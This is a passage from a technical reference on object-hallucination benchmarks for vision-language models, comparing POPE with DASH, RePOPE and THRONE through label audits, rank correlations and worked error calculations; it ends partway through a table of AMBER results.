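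Researchers still use gaps of this size to compare methods. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) changed how two open models from 2023 choose their words, to try to reduce hallucination. Their method beat the strongest alternative in all six comparisons on POPE, but by only 0.3 to 1.5 points of accuracy. That consistency makes a real effect more plausible, but F1 on the COCO questions also moved by up to 0.6 points when they changed how much of the image the method masks.

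A one-point gain in POPE accuracy doesn't have to come from fewer hallucinations. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) found in *DASH* that PaliGemma, a small open model from 2024, said "yes" to only 137 of the 4,500 questions about absent objects. They list its POPE accuracy as 87.2%, which implies about 1,150 errors over all 9,000 questions. Only about one error in eight was a hallucination, and in the rest the model said "no" to an object labeled as present. When they checked the 137 photos, they found the supposedly absent object in 35 and could not decide in another 31. That leaves 71 clear hallucinations, or 1.6% of the questions about absent objects. *RePOPE* (2025), which corrects POPE's labels, found that labeling errors significantly affect the results.

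Augustin and colleagues conclude that POPE is saturated: it produces too few real hallucinations to separate good models. This is convincing for absent objects, but PaliGemma still missed more than a fifth of the objects that were present.

### DASH: searching for photos that mislead a model

A low false-positive rate on POPE could mean that models have stopped hallucinating objects, or that its 500 COCO photos include too few of the scenes that trigger hallucinations. DASH (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations) tests the second possibility. For a given object, it searches ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, for images that don't contain the object but for which a chosen model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?"

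The search has four steps:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object but don't include it. For a hummingbird, one of these is a garden full of red flowers.
2. For each description, the program retrieves the 20 most similar images from the collection, which gives 1,000 per object. An object detector, a separate model that locates named objects, then checks them. The program discards every image in which the detector gives the object a confidence above 0.1, and keeps the others only if the vision-language model answers "yes".
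3. For each image that is left, the program retrieves 50 similar ones, without near-duplicates, and applies the same two filters. This shows whether the error is a one-off or recurs in similar scenes.
4. The program groups similar images into clusters.

This variant is called DASH-LLM, and it can find only associations that a language model thinks of. A second variant, DASH-OPT, turns each description into an artificial image and adjusts it over 25 rounds before using it as the search query. The adjustments minimise

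−log p(yes) − log(1 − p(object))

where p(yes) is the probability that the vision-language model answers "yes" and p(object) is the detector's confidence that the object is there. The sum is small only when the model is sure that it sees the object and the detector is sure that it is absent. The artificial images serve only as queries, and the results are images from the collection.

Augustin and colleagues ran both variants on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, with 380 object classes from four datasets. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. These totals combine six searches, so an image that misled two of the models can count twice. The totals also don't give a hallucination rate, because the program searched a huge collection for failures. Rare objects produced more of these errors than common ones. POPE could not have shown this with its 80 everyday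 categories.

Some of the errors are easy to understand. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in photos of bare mountainsides. DASH-OPT also found stranger errors, such as leopards reported in photos of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that "leopard beads", which have a spotted pattern, may explain this error, although the beads in these photos were of other kinds.

The search uses no human labels, so its results depend on the detector. Augustin and colleagues looked at ten DASH-OPT images for each of PaliGemma's 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of the images, and another 7.8% were unclear. Most of the errors came from a few categories, such as cars, where the detector didn't count vans and trucks as cars.

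They also reworded the question, and the result was very different from that of the earlier test on LLaVA. On the images that DASH-OPT had found for PaliGemma, the model said "yes" 88% of the time to "Can a leopard be seen in the image?" and similar questions, but only 28% of the time to questions of the form "Is leopard in the image?" PaliGemma's developers had trained it on the second wording, which made it answer that form more carefully but had little effect on its answers to the others. The two LLaVA-NeXT models' answers varied much less with the wording.

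### Do other models make the same errors?

Augustin and colleagues then tested the images on models they had not used in the search. For each model, the table gives the share of images that misled it, averaged over the six searches, and its recall on ordinary photos that do contain the objects.

| Model | Misled by | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP encoder | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP encoder | 43% | 77% |
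| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL-11B | 11% | 80% |

The errors carry over considerably, even to models from other developers. The two Prismatic models differ only in their vision encoder, so the encoder clearly matters. But the version with SigLIP also recognised fewer of the objects that were present, so part of its advantage may come from answering "no" more often. Qwen2-VL did better than either Prismatic model on both measures, and using a language model ten times larger made almost no difference to its results.

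### DASH-B compared with POPE

DASH-B is a fixed benchmark made from these images. Augustin and colleagues took only images that had misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, the largest and the most resistant of the models above. Two people then confirmed for 70 objects that the object was absent. This left 1,341 images, to which they added the same number of photos that do contain the objects. These are the results for six of the 18 models they list, in percent:

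| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | DASH-B false-positive rate | DASH-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 86.3 | 23.0 | 95.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6 | 77.5 | 42.7 | 97.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7 | 75.1 | 39.8 | 90.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.8 | 74.1 | 49.7 | 97.8 |
| PaliGemma-2-3B | 88.8 | 68.9 | 59.1 | 96.8 |
| Ovis2-2B | 89.4 | 61.7 | 72.7 | 96.1 |

The five open models' scores differ by at most about two points on POPE and almost 16 on DASH-B. PaliGemma-2-3B had a false-positive rate of 2.7% on POPE and 59.1% on DASH-B. Neither figure is the rate a user would see, since DASH-B contains only images that had already misled two strong models.

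GPT-4o-mini, the only proprietary model, has the lowest accuracy on POPE and the highest on DASH-B. Its POPE score is doubtful because it gave valid answers for only 77.5% of the images. Its lead on DASH-B may be partly due to how the images were chosen, because both models that picked them were open and GPT-4o-mini may make different mistakes from theirs.

Based on published accuracies, the rank correlation between POPE and DASH-B is about 0.2 across 14 models, or about 0.5 if GPT-4o-mini is removed. The 14 exclude the three models used in the search, which are at a disadvantage on DASH-B, and Ovis2-8B, whose listed POPE accuracy of 94.9% is identical to its share of correct "no" answers and may be a copying error. Some of the POPE scores come from other papers, which adds noise.

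Augustin and colleagues also avoid POPE's problem with models that always say "yes". Besides accuracy, they report the harmonic mean of recall and the true-negative rate, which is the share of absent objects for which the model correctly answers "no". A model that gives the same answer every time scores zero. The Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT, which said "yes" to about 90% of the absent objects in DASH-B, scores 18.7% on this measure, but its F1 would be about 68%, almost the same as LLaVA's on POPE in 2023.

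Further training on images from DASH lowered PaliGemma's false-positive rate on DASH-B from 73.6% to 54.1%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on POPE from 87.2% to 86.4%. A developer who looked only at POPE would have concluded that the training had made the model slightly worse.

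## RePOPE: the same answers scored against corrected labels

POPE marks an answer as wrong whenever it differs from COCO's label, even when the label is incorrect. Neuhaus and Hein, who also co-wrote DASH, rechecked all 500 photos and published corrected labels as *RePOPE* in April 2025. They scored 17 open models from 2024 and early 2025 against both sets of labels. By F1, POPE's main score, the two rankings are almost entirely different.

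### Which labels were wrong

Two people agreed on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous. The questions about present objects are the same in all three versions of POPE, so they need only one row in the table.

| Questions | Original label right | Original label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present objects | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent objects, random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
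| Absent objects, popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Absent objects, adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Absent objects, average | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from confusing an object with a similar or related one. COCO labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley on a plate as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels came from objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw.

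The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, a motorcycle as a motorised bicycle, or an airport vehicle as a car. COCO's annotators labelled these inconsistently, and Neuhaus and Hein removed the questions. They don't report how often their two annotators initially disagreed, so it's hard to know how many questions another pair would have removed.

Wrong labels are much more common among objects marked present than among those marked absent, partly because few objects are marked present in each photo. Suppose COCO lists 5 of its 80 categories for a photo, and the annotators added one by mistake and overlooked another. One in five "yes" labels is then wrong, but only one in 75 "no" labels. Random questions about absent objects will rarely ask about the one that the annotators overlooked. The popular and adversarial versions ask about it more often,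 because they choose objects that are common or that fit the scene, and such objects are more likely to be in the photo.

Benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a large photo collection for image classification, have a similar problem. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that label errors were 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in them as in ImageNet itself. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that selecting questions because models fail on them also raises the share of mislabeled ones.

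Other researchers have found errors of the same kinds in COCO and POPE. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* inspected thousands of object outlines and found mislabelled and missing objects. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already partly corrected POPE. It fixed a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV, and it dropped cases such as a table that might or might not be a dining table.

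The most recent check is in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026), which picked out the 340 of POPE's 9,000 questions that at least 27 of 30 models had answered against the label. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw neither the labels nor the models' answers, judged 296 of these labels to be wrong. Mohammad and Younis estimate that 8.5% of all POPE labels are wrong, though they add that several of these are ambiguous. RePOPE found 5.5% wrong and another 9% ambiguous, so the two audits roughly agree. But more than half of the 8.5% is extrapolated from a control sample in which Claude found 5 wrong labels among 92 questions. With a sample that small, the true rate among such questions could be from about 2% to 12%.

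### How high a perfect model could score

RePOPE marks 139 of the 1,500 "present" objects in each version of POPE as absent and another 207 as ambiguous. A model that sees perfectly therefore loses points on the original labels. If it answered every clear question correctly and matched COCO on half of the ambiguous ones, its accuracy would be 91.4% on the random version, 89.5% on the popular one and 89.0% on the adversarial one, or 90.0% on average. The best of the 17 models, Ovis2-8B, scored 90.5%.

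This helps explain why so many models have POPE accuracies in the high eighties. It also means a model can score higher by matching COCO's labeling mistakes. InternVL2.5-26B reached 94.7% on the random version, more than three points above what a perfect model would score.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SpecLook*, show how the corrected labels change the error count of a newer model. In their system, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B answers a question on its own when its confidence is high and it judges zooming in unnecessary. On POPE, 234 of these answers were wrong according to the original labels. RePOPE's labels make 137 of them correct and remove 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors. Because the model's confidence was high for these answers, the share of false errors is probably lower among its other answers.

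### Which errors changed the ranking

The next table shows results for three models before and after rescoring. The counts are averages over the three versions of POPE, so some are not whole numbers. The number in a model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Labels | True positives | Misses | False positives | F1 from counts | Published F1 | Rank by published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
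| InternVL2.5-26B | original | 1,402.0 | 98.0 | 216.7 | 89.9% | 90.1% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | corrected | 1,167.7 | 12.0 | 214.7 | 91.2% | 91.3% | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | original | 1,246.0 | 254.0 | 64.0 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | corrected | 1,101.3 | 78.3 | 60.0 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 2 |
| Ovis2-4B | original | 1,294.0 | 206.0 | 86.0 | 89.9% | 89.9% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | corrected | 1,123.7 | 56.0 | 84.0 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 1 |

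For InternVL2.5-78B on the corrected labels, for example, F1 is

2 × 1,101.3 / (2 × 1,101.3 + 60.0 + 78.3) = 94.1%

The published scores differ slightly because they average the F1 of the three versions, whereas this calculation averages the counts first. On the original labels, the difference is enough to move InternVL2.5-26B out of first place, and Ovis2-8B would lead with 90.0%.

Nearly all of the change comes from the misses, many of which were correct answers marked wrong, such as "no" when asked about a laptop in a photo that showed a mouse and keyboard. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-78B has about 176 fewer misses and Ovis2-4B has 150 fewer, but InternVL2.5-26B has only 86 fewer because it had few to begin with. PaliGemma's miss rate falls from 23% of present objects on POPE to 13% on the corrected labels.

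The published counts also show how the models answered the 346 questions whose "yes" label turned out to be wrong or ambiguous. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to about 73% of them, Ovis2-4B to about 53% and InternVL2.5-78B to about 46%. Under the original labels, these "yes" answers all counted as true positives, which favoured the model that answered "yes" most often.

False positives hardly changed on average because a rise on the random version offset a fall on the adversarial version. On the random version, InternVL2.5-26B's false positives rose from 60 to 111, and those of most other models also roughly doubled. The 139 objects that had been wrongly labelled as present now counted as absent, and they are harder than random absent objects because something similar is in the photo. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" for at least 51 of these 139 objects, or 37%, compared with 4% of the original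 random objects. On the adversarial version, its false positives fell from 361 to 317 because many objects previously counted as invented were in the photo or were ambiguous.

### Almost no correlation between the two rankings

RePOPE doesn't report a rank correlation, but the published ranks are enough to calculate one. Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks by average F1.

| Model | Rank, original labels | Rank, corrected labels | d² |
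|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 81 |
| Ovis2-8B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 12 | 64 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Ovis2-2B | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 | 16 | 81 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 8 | 13 | 25 |
| Ovis2-1B | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 11 | 17 | 36 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 100 |
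| LLaVA-OneVision | 13 | 5 | 64 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 100 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 15 | 7 | 64 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 812, so Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 812 / (17 × (17² − 1)) = 1 − 4,872 / 4,896 ≈ 0.005

When models are ranked by average score, a model's rank on the original labels is therefore practically no help in predicting its rank on the corrected ones. The same calculation gives 0.28 for the random version, 0.14 for the popular one and 0.70 for the adversarial one. On the adversarial version, Ovis2-8B, Ovis2-4B and InternVL2.5-78B are the top three models with either set of labels.

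Correcting the labels barely changes how the models rank on precision or on recall. The rank correlation between the original and corrected labels is about 0.99 for precision and 0.97 for recall. The F1 ranking can still change drastically because the models with the highest recall tend to have the lowest precision, which leaves their F1 scores close together. On the original labels, the top 12 models are within 1.4 points of each other. Removing the misses that were really label errors helped the cautious models most, enough to reverse the order.

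Corrected labels don't always change how systems rank. Ding and Zhang rescored their own method and a competing one, SpecEyes, on RePOPE. Their method stayed ahead on all three versions, and its lead on the adversarial version grew from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8, depending on which larger model it used.

### The same errors ranked by F1 and by accuracy

A model's rank can change by several places depending on the score used, even when the labels stay the same. On the original labels, InternVL2.5-78B ranks 12th by F1 but ties for 4th by accuracy. Comparing three models with almost the same number of errors shows why.

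| Model | Misses | False positives | All errors | Accuracy | Rank by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 98 | 217 | 315 | 89.5% | 1 |
| Ovis2-2B | 170 | 149 | 319 | 89.4% | 6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 254 | 64 | 318 | 89.4% | 12 |

These models have nearly the same accuracy. F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so the model with the fewest misses ranks first, even though it answered "yes" for 14.4% of the absent objects, compared with 4.3% for the model in 12th place.

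Label errors still affect the ranking when models are scored by accuracy. The rank correlation between original and corrected labels is 0.25, with ties broken by the error counts, which is higher than for F1 but still low. InternVL2.5-26B falls from 3rd to a tie for 13th, and InternVL2.5-78B rises to 1st.

The corrected labels are also unbalanced. POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, but RePOPE has about 1,180 present and 1,549 absent ones per version, because most of the relabelled and removed questions had a "yes" label. A model that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 56.8% on RePOPE, compared with 50% on POPE. Accuracy on RePOPE therefore slightly favours models that tend to answer "no". Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on present and absent objects, would avoid this.

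The uneven mix affects F1 too. If the models kept their recall and false-positive rates on an even mix, InternVL2.5-26B's F1 would be 93.0% and Ovis2-4B's 94.9%. The gap between them would shrink by about a third, and InternVL2.5-26B would be 8th instead of 10th. The corrected answers therefore account for most of its fall, and the mix for the rest.

### Which changes are larger than the sampling error

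Neuhaus and Hein rescored the same answers, so chance plays no part in the shift itself. It does matter for whether the models would finish in the same order on 500 other photos. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 90% on 3,000 questions this is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0055

or 0.55 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.1 points either way.

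This is probably too optimistic, because POPE asks six questions about each photo, and a model may get several of them wrong if the photo is dark or cluttered. Miller found that accounting for such groups of questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. In the extreme case, where a model gets all six questions about a photo right or all six wrong, POPE would have only 500 independent results and a standard error of 1.34 points. Averaging the three versions helps less than tripling the questions would, because the versions share their photos and all their questions about present objects. Ding and Zhang count photos instead of questions in their significance tests for this reason.

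Comparing two models requires the error of the difference between their scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models on the same questions and found that this error is usually about as large as the error of a single accuracy. If that also holds for POPE, two models need to be about 1.1 points apart before the gap is unlikely to be chance, or about 2.6 points apart in the extreme case of 500 independent results.

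By this standard, most of the original ranking contains little information. The ten models ranked 3rd to 12th by accuracy all score between 88.7% and 89.5% on the original labels. On the corrected labels, they range from 90.5% to 94.9%, so RePOPE both reorders them and separates them better.

On the original labels, the two InternVL models were 0.1 points apart in accuracy, which is no evidence of a difference. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-78B leads the other by 3.3 points, more than even the stricter margin. Ovis2-4B's rise from 3rd to 1st means much less, because its accuracy is within about 0.1 points of InternVL2.5-78B's and Ovis2-8B's. Any of the three could come first on other photos.

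A few pairs of models seem to have swapped ranks. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama led PaliGemma2-3B by 1.9 points of F1 on the original labels but trailed it by 3.1 points on the corrected ones. F1 has about the same standard error as accuracy here, so the 1.1-point threshold roughly applies to it too. Both gaps exceed that threshold, though the first would not pass the stricter test.

These margins account only for the choice of questions. The way a program reads the answers can change scores by more. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found that two ways of extracting "yes" or "no" from the same LLaVA-1.5 output gave adversarial F1 scores 6.1 points apart.

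## THRONE: the same models describing images and answering yes or no

RePOPE shows that labels can change how models rank on the same yes-or-no questions, but not whether models that answer these questions well also describe images well. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 open models on both tasks and found almost no relation between the two rankings. It calls an invented object in a description a Type I hallucination and a wrong answer to a question with fixed options a Type II hallucination. In one example, LLaVA v1.5 describes a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a car and doesn't mention a traffic light. When asked whether there is a traffic light, it wrongly answers "yes".

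### How THRONE reads a description

THRONE uses language models instead of CHAIR's word matching to decide which objects a description reports. It has four steps:

1. The vision-language model describes each of 5,000 COCO photos in reply to "Describe this image in detail."
2. Three language models read the description without the photo. For each of the 80 COCO categories, they answer three questions: whether the object is in the image, whether the text implies that it is, and whether the text explicitly mentions it. All three are versions of FLAN-T5, a small open model.
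3. This gives nine answers per category. The object counts as reported if all nine are "yes" and as unreported if all nine are "no". The program ignores the category for that photo if the answers are mixed.
4. The program compares the results with COCO's labels, calculates precision and recall for each category, and averages them over the 80 categories. A toaster therefore counts as much as a person, although people appear in far more photos.

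For most models, the unanimity rule excludes only 2% to 4% of the results. But even 2.4% is about two of the 80 categories per description, and a typical description mentions only two or three. A simple majority vote would exclude nothing, and it would lower LLaVA v1.3's score from 76.5% to 73.9% and put MiniGPT-v2 slightly ahead of MiniGPT-4 instead of slightly behind.

The main score is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. The general formula, with precision P and recall R, is

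Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1. Kaul and colleagues chose β = 0.5 because they wanted to measure hallucinations, which lower precision. In terms of counts, the formula becomes

F0.5 = 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + 0.25 FN + FP)

so one invented object costs as much as four misses. Model A from the first section of this reference, which over-reports objects, had a higher F1 than Model B, which misses them. With F0.5 the order reverses, and A scores 76.4% and B 86.0%.

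To check the method, Kaul and colleagues had people review 165 descriptions, 15 from each model. Where THRONE and CHAIR found the same objects, 4 of 157 judgements were wrong. Where they differed, THRONE was wrong in 30 of 376 judgements and CHAIR in 111 of 477. Weighting these results by how often the two methods agree gives a precision of about 96% for THRONE and 91% for CHAIR. Most of THRONE's errors came from COCO's definitions, such as counting a computer monitor as a TV. The reviewers made only about three or four judgements per description, so the check probably provides little evidence about objects in the text that THRONE missed.

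### Eleven models on both tests

The rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was 0.2. It was 0.4 between THRONE and POPE-C, the exhaustive version of POPE. Two versions of LLaVA show how far the tests can disagree (all figures in percent):

| | LLaVA v1.3 | LLaVA v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| POPE precision | 58.0 | 81.9 |
| POPE recall | 98.4 | 90.8 |
| POPE F1 | 73.0 | 86.1 |
| THRONE precision | 79.9 | 69.9 |
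| THRONE recall | 65.3 | 56.4 |
| THRONE F0.5 | 76.5 | 66.8 |

Because half of POPE's questions are about present objects, the false-positive rate equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision. This gives about 71% for v1.3 and 20% for v1.5, so the newer version was much better at rejecting absent objects. But its descriptions had lower precision and lower recall, so no choice of β would put it ahead on THRONE. The median description was similar in length, at 532 characters for v1.3 and 509 for v1.5, so length doesn't explain the difference.

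Eleven models are too few to estimate a correlation well. A standard approximation converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about √(1.06 / (n − 3)), or 0.36 for 11 models. Converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.72 for the correlation of 0.2, and from −0.28 to 0.81 for the correlation of 0.4. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate negative relation to a fairly strong positive one, and are not enough to establish that POPE-C agrees with THRONE better than POPE does. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several of the models are versions of one another. The paper's abstract says that the two kinds of hallucination are "often anti-correlated", but both reported correlations are positive.

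### How much of the disagreement comes from the scoring

POPE and THRONE also differ in their photos, their mix of present and absent objects, and their formula. In an appendix, Kaul and colleagues rescored their existing descriptions using only the kind of balanced sample of objects that POPE uses, which makes it possible to separate these differences from the effect of the format. The middle column below gives the F1 of those descriptions over all sampled objects, which is close to how POPE scores answers. The last column gives THRONE scores on Objects365, a photo collection with 365 object categories.

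| Model | THRONE on COCO (F0.5) | Same descriptions, POPE-style scoring (F1) | THRONE on Objects365 (F0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral | 77.5 | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| LLaVA v1.3 | 76.5 | 71.6 | 45.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.1 | 78.1 | 48.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 75.5 | 70.8 | 44.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 46.8 |
| LRV-Instruction-v2 | 73.5 | 67.7 | 43.3 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 68.7 | 75.2 | 42.8 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2.1 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 42.8 |
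| LLaVA v1.5 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 48.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 66.7 | 72.0 | 42.6 |
| Otter-Image | 22.9 | 45.7 | 7.7 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is only about 0.4, even though both are based on the tested model's descriptions rather than yes-or-no answers. A good part of the disagreement between THRONE and POPE could therefore come from the choice of objects and the scoring formula. For example, LLaVA v1.5 trails v1.3 by 9.7 points in the first column but leads by 0.4 in the second. The two formats still give different results, because v1.5 leads by 13 points on POPE itself.

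*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) uses a similar design. It keeps POPE's objects and formula but has GPT-4o-mini check whether the model's description mentions each object. Comparing these scores with the same model's ordinary POPE scores would isolate the effect of asking for a description instead of a yes or no better than comparing THRONE with POPE.

### A second set of photos

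Kaul and colleagues removed one model as an outlier and report a rank correlation of 0.9 between THRONE scores on COCO and Objects365. They take this as evidence that the results don't depend on the photos. The published scores give a correlation of 0.9 only if the removed model was LLaVA v1.5, which ranks 9th on COCO and 2nd on Objects365. Across all 11 models, the correlation is about 0.70 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.92).

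The removal matters because LLaVA v1.5 is the best example of a model that improved on POPE but got worse at describing images. On Objects365, it got better at describing them, scoring 48.4% against v1.3's 45.9%. The paper also compares two other models with their successors, and notes that the successors generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on THRONE. On COCO, MiniGPT-v2 trails MiniGPT-4 by 0.3 points and LLaMA-Adapter-v2.1 trails v2 by 0.6. On Objects365, MiniGPT-v2 leads by 1.9 points and the two LLaMA-Adapter versions tie. So none of the three successors is worse on Objects365, and the evidence that models got better at answering questions without getting better at describing images comes mainly from COCO.

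### Why F1 collapses on POPE-C

POPE-C has 80 questions for each of 5,000 photos, or 400,000 per model, whereas POPE's three versions together cover at most 12 categories per photo. All 11 models had a lower F1 on POPE-C than on POPE, and LLaVA v1.3 fell from 73.0% to 14.3%. Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination because it leaves out most absent objects.

But F1 would fall even if the models behaved in exactly the same way, as it did for Models A and B when most questions were about absent objects. To calculate the effect, let π be the share of questions about present objects, R the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N questions, the model correctly answers "yes" to πRN and wrongly answers "yes" to (1 − π)fN, so

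P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

On POPE, π is 50%. The paper doesn't give π for POPE-C, but COCO photos show about three of the 80 categories on average, so π is roughly 3.75%. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of π and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). That is 66.7% on POPE and about 7.2% on POPE-C.

The formula also predicts what each model would score on POPE-C if its recall and false-positive rate stayed as they were on POPE. For LLaVA v1.3, precision would be

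P = 0.0375 × 0.984 / (0.0375 × 0.984 + 0.9625 × 0.713) ≈ 5.1%

and F1 would be 9.7%. The table compares the predictions with the published results, in percent.

| | LLaVA v1.3 | LLaVA v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on POPE | 73.0 | 86.1 |
| F1 predicted for POPE-C from the new mix alone | 9.7 | 25.7 |
| F1 measured on POPE-C | 14.3 | 69.7 |
| False-positive rate on POPE | 71 | 20 |
| False-positive rate on POPE-C | 46 | 2.3 |

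The new mix alone would have caused a larger drop than the one observed. The drop was smaller because both models wrongly said "yes" to a smaller share of the absent objects on POPE-C. This makes sense, since POPE-C adds all the easy absent objects that POPE's popular and adversarial versions leave out. The false-positive rates on POPE-C are estimates that assume the published precision pools all answers instead of averaging over categories. For v1.3, the rate would be higher on POPE-C than on POPE only if photos showed more than about 4.5 of the 80 categories on average. For v1.5, they would have to show more than about 20 categories.

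Whether POPE underestimates hallucination therefore depends on the question being asked. POPE overstates how often these models say "yes" to an absent object chosen at random, but understates how many false reports they would make if asked about every category. With 77 absent categories per photo, a false-positive rate of 46% means about 35 false reports, and even 2.3% means nearly two. Precision on POPE-C is the relevant figure for tagging photos with every category a model recognises, while the false-positive rate on POPE's harder questions is more relevant when asking about one plausible object.

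Scoring descriptions on a POPE-style sample has the same effect. It raised the THRONE score by an average of 10.9 points according to the appendix, or 12.3 according to the main text. Over all objects, LLaVA v1.5's precision rose from 68.1% to 81.5%, while its recall rose only from 61.0% to 64.4%. With three present categories per photo, these figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 15%. The descriptions were the same, so the sample made precision look better even though it concentrated on the objects the model was most likely to invent.

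### Whether models deny what they have described

To defend POPE, Li and colleagues had checked two models' answers against their descriptions and found that the models rarely denied an object they had mentioned. This doesn't conflict with a low correlation between POPE and THRONE, because a model can also say "yes" to many objects it would never mention. Using the same estimate of three present categories per photo, one can compare the two LLaVA models' descriptions with their answers on POPE-C:

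| | Present objects reported | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA v1.3, descriptions | 65% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA v1.3, answers | 99% | 46% |
| LLaVA v1.5, descriptions | 61% | 1.1% |
| LLaVA v1.5, answers | 86% | 2.3% |

LLaVA v1.3 rarely mentioned absent objects when describing images, but it answered "yes" for nearly half of them when asked whether they were present. A model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on the check of mentioned objects.

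The check also combines real and invented objects. Most objects that a model mentions are in the photo, so a "yes" is usually correct and reveals little about hallucination. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested only the invented objects. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photos, asked it about each object that CHAIR counted as hallucinated, and deleted the object from the description if the model answered "no". CHAIR's per-object hallucination rate fell from 14.3% to 9.3%, and its per-caption rate fell from 49% to 36%.

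The share of invented objects that the model denied follows from these rates. Out of 100 mentioned objects, 14.3 were invented. If the model denied d of them, then

(14.3 − d) / (100 − d) = 0.093

which gives d ≈ 5.5, or 39% of the invented objects. The model stood by the other 61%. Some of those may be correct, since CHAIR also counts objects that COCO's annotators overlooked. The experiment doesn't show how many real objects the model would have denied, because it included no questions about them.

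A small manual check suggests that such wrong denials are rare. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, turned statements from LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions into short questions and checked a sample of 100 answers. For questions about whether an object was present, 94% of the "no" answers and 97% of the "yes" answers were correct. The 97% could be consistent with a model that confirms 61% of the objects it invents, because it mentions far more real objects than invented ones. If it confirmed all 85.7 real objects and 8.8 invented ones out of every 100 it mentioned, 91% of its "yes" answers would be correct. A sample of 100 answers, split among objects, attributes and relationships, is too small to rule out a true rate of 91%.

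### Newer models and changes to a single model

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of THRONE and POPE with models from 2025 or 2026. POPE would now be a poor choice for such a comparison. In *To See or To Please*, the top six of nine newer models were within 3 points of each other on F1, so small errors could change much of the ranking.

The closest substitutes are papers that report results for both parts of AMBER, the description task and the yes-or-no questions. The questions cover attributes and relationships as well as object presence. In the table, the results for the first three models come from *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026), and those for the last three come from *SAVAA* (2026). All figures are percentages.

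| Source | Model | Invented share of mentioned objects | Descriptions with an invented object | F1 on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.7 | 19.0 | 74.8 |
| Jeong and colleagues | InstructBLIP-7B | 4.6 | 24.4 | 81.4 |
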